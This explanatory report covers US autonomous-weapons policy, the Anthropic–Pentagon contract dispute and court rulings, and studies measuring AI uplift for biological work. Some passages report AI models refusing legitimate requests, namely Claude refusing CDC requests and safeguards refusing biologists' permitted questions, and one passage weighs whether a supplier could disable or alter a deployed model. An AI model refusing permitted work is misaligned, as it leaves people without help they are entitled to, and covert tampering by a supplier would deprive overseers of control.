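- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption. A drone that a commander sends to hunt for armoured vehicles or people carrying rifles would need both reviews, since it is not defending anything. But the directive does not ban either kind of drone, so the three officials could approve a weapon that the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit.

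In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticised this provision and the lack of transparency around the process. A waiver does not lift the separate duties on testing, legal review and human judgement, but the senior officials would no longer have to confirm that a programme had met them. The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

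### Pressure on the directive in 2026

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, 2026). The strategy required the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to make AI suppliers accept all lawful uses. It also described moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. A new board gained the power to waive internal requirements not set by statute. As written, this power could extend to the directive's reviews, although there is no public evidence that the board has waived any of them.

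President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. No revised version appears to have been published by early December.

The memorandum leaves the direction of the rewrite open. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI is reliable and controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor and correct a system. The order to update the directive mentions respect for the chain of command but not human judgement. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of American troops and of civilians in countries that host them. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily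 fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country would expel US forces. This military argument for careful testing should carry some weight even with officials who mainly want speed.

Other Pentagon documents have moved towards more autonomy. The armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This promises more than the directive does, and an official's statement does not bind commanders.

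In October the Pentagon also ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information, according to the announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who refuse a request must give written reasons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the order in November. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, because they shoot at drones under an operator's supervision. The order therefore does not bypass the directive, but it gives lawyers less time and makes it harder for officials to refuse requests.

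The best evidence on whether staff follow such policies comes from a report published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. According to KJZZ, the auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, about six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people, but had filled only three of the posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

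The number of weapons needing review may soon grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", among other systems, by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If many such weapons arrive at once, the Pentagon will have to assign more staff to the reviews, rush them or exempt more weapons.

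### What Congress requires

Each year Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, so the committees may learn of a revision before the public does. The 2025 act also requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

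The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. This is useful because the Pentagon could otherwise easily grant a waiver in secret. But the requirement gives Congress only information, and to stop a weapon Congress would have to pass a law or withhold money. The act also provides for a team to develop ways of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, and a committee to consider the military effects of far more capable AI.

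The fiscal 2027 act could go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. One section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review. In October only the Senate's version contained that section.

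In a memo of 30 November, the leaders of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command project said they planned to consult Congress on the new command's powers by the end of the year (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If legislation did not follow, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### What governments have promised one another

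The United States also tried to spread its approach to other countries. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments are supposed to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, test systems for defined purposes, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. These measures resemble those in Directive 3000.09, but the declaration is not legally binding and nobody checks whether governments follow it.

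A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China declined.

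The A Coruña text was also non-binding. It affirmed that people remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encouraged clear chains of command, testing, training and some sharing of information about national oversight. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but not to restrict themselves while rivals moved ahead. Still, most of these measures would place little burden on a careful army. The refusals by the United States and China suggest that they were unwilling to accept even a shared political standard at that point.

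### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Governments have agreed more on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that people would remain in control of decisions to use them. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders.

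The Lima statement covers less than the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the Lima wording, a president could still make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system, with only minutes to question it. The statement set up no procedure for checking compliance, and Russia was not part of it. Congress went further for the United States in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

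Governments have good reasons to keep this promise even without inspections. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, and a country gains little if its rivals believe that its machines might. But with drones, jamming and the pace of fighting give an army an immediate reason to let software choose targets.

### What China and Russia say about their own forces

China's December 2021 position paper on military AI called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to bear the final responsibility. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon must have all five features, the category is extremely narrow, since few commanders would want a weapon they could never switch off. Both papers set out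 what states in general should do. China has not published an approval procedure for its own forces comparable to the Pentagon's.

Russia's defence ministry adopted a "concept" in 2022 for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI, and the government presented it to the CCW's expert group in 2023. Under the concept, people remain responsible for the use of these weapons and should keep control over them, but the published text is much less specific than the Pentagon's directive about who must approve what.

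Such general language may exclude very little. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone attack that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Operators had apparently directed the drone to the station, where its software selected a target, probably propane tanks. This account is based on wreckage examined by Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. If this account is right, Russia could still say that a person had controlled the attack by choosing the petrol station. Deliberately choosing a civilian site would be at least as serious a legal problem as the software.

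### How far a self-imposed rule can go

Armed forces can put their own rules into effect much faster than governments can agree on a treaty. Directive 3000.09 applied from the day the deputy secretary approved it, and officials can use it to stop a programme before any weapon exists. It also reflects knowledge of how weapons fail. For example, it requires reviews to be repeated after a major software change, which is more exact than anything the expert group adopted in September. Officials can also add safeguards without waiting for other countries. The Arms Control Association found that the 2023 version of the directive looked very similar to the first but added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

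These principles require AI to be "traceable" and "reliable", and the directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Yet the United States was among the governments that had references to reliability, explainability and traceability removed from the Geneva text. It evidently accepts these standards as its own policy but does not want an obligation to other countries to meet them, probably because it can change its own policy whenever it wants, as Trump's order of June shows.

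A general who ignores the directive may lose a command, and a programme that fails review may lose its funding. But the people who impose these penalties report to the same secretary who is pressing for speed. Foreign governments can rely on these safeguards even less, because they do not see the reviews and will not learn of most waivers. Congress could write the two reviews into law and set conditions for any waiver. A later administration would then need Congress's agreement to abolish the reviews or the conditions.

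## Can a company forbid the military to use its AI for some purposes?

Where neither a treaty nor Congress limits how the Pentagon uses AI, a supplier can still try to set limits in its contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this. It was free to ask for such terms and to turn down work without them. But when it refused to drop its last two restrictions in early 2026, the Pentagon excluded it from defence work under two laws. A federal judge struck down one exclusion in August, and an appeals court upheld the other in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the second ruling.

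### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI at about the same time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and relies mostly on facts that neither side disputes.

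Anthropic's usage policy for military customers let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon does not seem to have considered these limits a security risk at first, since its security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

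In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy made the "lawful use" clause compulsory in every contract for AI services.

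Two incidents added to the Pentagon's distrust. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive also asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not name anything the company had done to stop it. Having to call is the more serious complaint, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer. But Anthropic had offered the call as a way to relax its limits, and the company was not asking to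 approve ordinary operations.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies that depended on Claude had six months to replace it.

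The Pentagon completed the formal exclusions on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because challenges under one of the two laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### Why "adversary" and "manipulate" led to different results

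Both laws let the defence secretary keep a risky supplier out of military technology, but they define the risk differently.

| | Judge Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
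| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed the original version after a Senate committee warned in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the law targets covert attacks. Openly stating what a product may not be used for is quite different from a covert attack, even if the customer finds the company stubborn.

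She also examined whether Anthropic could sabotage the Pentagon's use of Claude. In his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

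Lin found that the government had acted mainly to punish Anthropic for speaking out, which violated the First Amendment. Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo had cited its dealings with the press as a reason for the higher risk. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Nothing showed that it had considered milder measures, and Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had provided the risk assessment, although the rules require one from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere.

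In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which contains section 4713. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because this training changes how the product works. Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState), but the majority held that its motive was irrelevant.

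The majority has good grounds for saying that "any person" covers more people than "an adversary", but its reading of "manipulate" is harder to accept. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". That definition could cover any software firm, since they all arrange what their products do, and every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but judges defer heavily to him on such questions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Lawyers often read a general word at the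 end of a list in the light of the words before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both suggest hostility, though "extract data" is more neutral, which helps the majority.

The judges also focused on different kinds of restriction. The majority relied on what Anthropic trains Claude to refuse, while Lin described the military usage policy as a contractual limit that the company has no technical means to enforce. A model can be subject to both. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Unexpected refusals could be dangerous in a military operation, but the Pentagon could test for them and reject a model that failed, whatever the contract said about autonomous weapons.

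Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that her dissent depended on the definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since otherwise she would have been agreeing with the majority on the point.

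### Where the exclusion stands now

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's broader ban on doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers had already retreated from that ban in the California case. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they gave an assurance that contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

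The Pentagon reviewed the section 4713 exclusion and reaffirmed it in June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court ("en banc"). It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as CNA reports in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

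Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the government's claim that nothing important is at stake is also weak, because the ruling could apply to any company that designs limits into its software.

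### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic, and later published part of the text. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but says they will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is much weaker than Anthropic's limit, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI pointed out that the contract cites the 2023 version of the directive, so loosening the directive later should not change the terms. If that is right, the clause protects against a later change in policy, but the 2023 policy already permits autonomous weapons.

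OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would oversee the work. This may restrict more than the clause does, since a model in a distant data centre can't guide a drone that has lost its radio link. Such a model could still pick targets for weapons that stay connected. In an internal memo that the district court describes, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

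xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work earlier in February, according to Axios. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to similar terms. Google's contract reportedly says that its AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so these words appear to state an intention that Google could not enforce. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, for lawful operational use on its classified networks.

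Google once had a stricter rule than Anthropic's. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both pledges on 4 February 2025, and needed nobody's permission to do so. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not exclude any type of weapon. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

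A year earlier, in January 2024, OpenAI had also loosened its policy. It deleted a general ban on "military and warfare" uses but still told users not to develop weapons with its models.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a weapon's funding, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. An army that buys from ten suppliers could also have to follow ten sets of private rules, some of which might reflect the owner's politics more than any technical concern. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says that accountable officials must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

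This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could go elsewhere and repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. It is a much weaker reason for Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from other private firms. In court, a government lawyer described a narrower worry, that Anthropic might secretly change its software (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*), but Lin found no articulable reason to believe that it would.

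Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he has also said the limits concern broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military. Manufacturers often set limits of this kind. An aircraft maker, for example, states a maximum load, and an air force that exceeds it can't reasonably blame the maker if the wing fails. The unpredictability that Katsas and Rao raised at the hearing supports Anthropic's argument, because if nobody can be sure how Claude will behave, that is a reason to distrust it with targets. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind.

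But Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it may not know what other safeguards a weapon has or how the Pentagon has tested the whole system. The reliability argument would also weaken as models improve.

This argument applies less well to surveillance, where a model could do harm by working as intended. American agencies can buy some personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers without a warrant. Searching such data by hand takes many analysts, but an AI model could combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people. Amodei objected mainly that existing law did not anticipate this. He may well be right, but how much privacy Americans should have is a political question, and making a good AI model gives a company no special authority to answer it.

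### Why a contract clause is a weak substitute for law

Anthropic might not know if the Pentagon broke the terms. It can't read the prompts or see the risk scores recorded by the monitoring tool in the government version of Claude. The company could sue for breach of contract if it found out, but the evidence would probably be classified. People under surveillance, or the family of someone a weapon killed by mistake, would normally have no rights under the contract.

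Enforcement is harder still when a company releases a model for anyone to download. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version for military purposes. Meta said they had no permission, but it could not take the model back. The same month, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from the ban.

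A clause also binds only the customers of the company that insists on it. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement soon showed he had alternatives. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of some uses but did not end them. It might have achieved more if all the leading developers had held to the same two limits, but each had a commercial reason to accept work another turned down.

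Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion on 8 April, it noted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and some evidence that the dispute had even helped the company financially (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Defence contracts are a small part of Anthropic's business. A start-up that depended on military work could not take the same risk, and after the September ruling its lawyers would have to warn it that limits built into its product might count as manipulation.

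A contract that allows "all lawful uses" has a different weakness, because it restricts the military only as much as the law does. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons as a class, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them. A contract that refers to this policy gives the Pentagon considerable power to change its own obligations, unless the contract specifies the version in force on a certain date, as OpenAI says its contract does.

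Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing the limits into a statute. It could prohibit particular uses regardless of which company supplied the model, require the Pentagon to keep records of how it uses AI, and let auditors with security clearances inspect those records. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. These reports would help, although a supplier can report only what it can see. A statute would also meet the Pentagon's democratic objection, because elected representatives would set the limits and could change them if they turned out to be wrong.

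## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Governments that want to restrict AI models because of biological weapons assume that the models give people help they could not easily get elsewhere. The most direct test so far, a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, found no significant benefit for beginners on its main measure. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the stronger models of late 2026.

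### From written tests to the laboratory

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other help, usually the internet. The cheapest studies compare a model's score on a written test with experts' scores, which doesn't measure uplift directly. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts. Its 322 questions typically describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the likely cause. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Newer models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

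People get less out of the models than these scores suggest. Novices who took the virology test with AI scored 28% in a study by Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. That was higher than the experts' score but about half of what the newer models scored alone. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks in the same study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

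In planning studies, participants write a plan for an attack or a piece of laboratory work, and experts grade it. The think tank RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in how viable their plans were, so a gap at least that large would arise by chance 64% of the time if the chatbots made no difference. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and also found no significant effect. Later models have done better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

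How much a model seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Reflection's model Beam gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, a model already on the market. Reflection warned that the study was not statistically significant and included no laboratory work. The comparison is reasonable for a company that wants to know how much risk one more release adds. But if every developer compares its model only with the one before it, each release may look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

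Some of the most alarming evidence comes from experts whom AI companies ask to test their chatbots. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, quotes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who said one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. These accounts give good reason to doubt the chatbots' safeguards, but they do not measure how much a chatbot would help someone make a weapon, because nobody compared the answers with what the same expert could have found online or tested whether the advice would work.

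Only a laboratory study can show whether people can turn AI's advice into results, and such studies are rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran with colleagues who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It argues that real uplift means making a beginner competent at a complete task. The pilot had too few participants to show how often that happens.

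### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory study. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

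The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The three core tasks resembled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic code, but used harmless materials. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

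| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. People with AI generally got further through the individual steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Over the weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

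One of the study's three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, and staff from several of these companies helped design and run the study. A finding of low uplift would suit companies that want to avoid regulation. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind judging made the result hard to bias.

### What the numbers allow one to say

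AI may have had an effect even though the trial found no significant difference. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a further analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, where a ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone. The estimate implies that about 28 would with AI, but the data are compatible with any number from 15 to 52.

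AI probably helped novices a little (the estimated chance of any benefit is 85.5%), but it very probably did not make them five times as successful. The trial does not show that AI gives no help. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, although other versions of the statistical model gave similar results.

This modest finding surprised the experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result. Their median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists among them were the least accurate, forecasting 30% without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters with strong track records but no special knowledge of biology came closest.

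### Why the trial does not describe the models of late 2026

Participants in the trial, which ended on 22 August 2025, mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why AI helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) concludes that wrong advice from the models may be part of the reason.

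Rodriguez and colleagues looked at the DNA task, where the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. The original coding suggested that 56 participants with AI had asked for the right materials and that most then failed in the lab. But the notebooks showed that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more had the right materials but used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

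This suggests that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much. Better advice removes one cause of failure, and some of the 27 might have failed at the lab work anyway. SecureBio's staff have also argued publicly that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection, so it is not a neutral party. Forecasters who had learned the 2025 result expected little change. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

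Late-2026 models still have a clear weakness in deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints improved the agents' choices, so they often had the knowledge but did not apply it. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, is looking for partners for this work, so it has an interest in showing that there is a problem to solve.

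### What the developers have concluded

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" risk in biology since July 2025, starting with ChatGPT agent. Under its rules, a model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said at the time that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier. It now finds that its 2026 models reach its threshold for help with known weapons, but not its higher threshold for help with novel weapons that could be more destructive.

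These judgements are compatible with the trial. OpenAI asked whether it could rule out meaningful help, and an interval that reaches 2.62 does not rule it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes much the same position. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It also says that how far material obstacles still hold people back is hard to tell.

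Developers set their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them, and they have reasons both to give and to avoid a "High" rating. The rating obliges a company to pay for safeguards, which annoy biologists when the model refuses their legitimate questions. But it also signals that the product is powerful, and may help justify rules that hurt competitors who give their models away. The ratings are therefore useful as warnings but cannot replace outside measurement.

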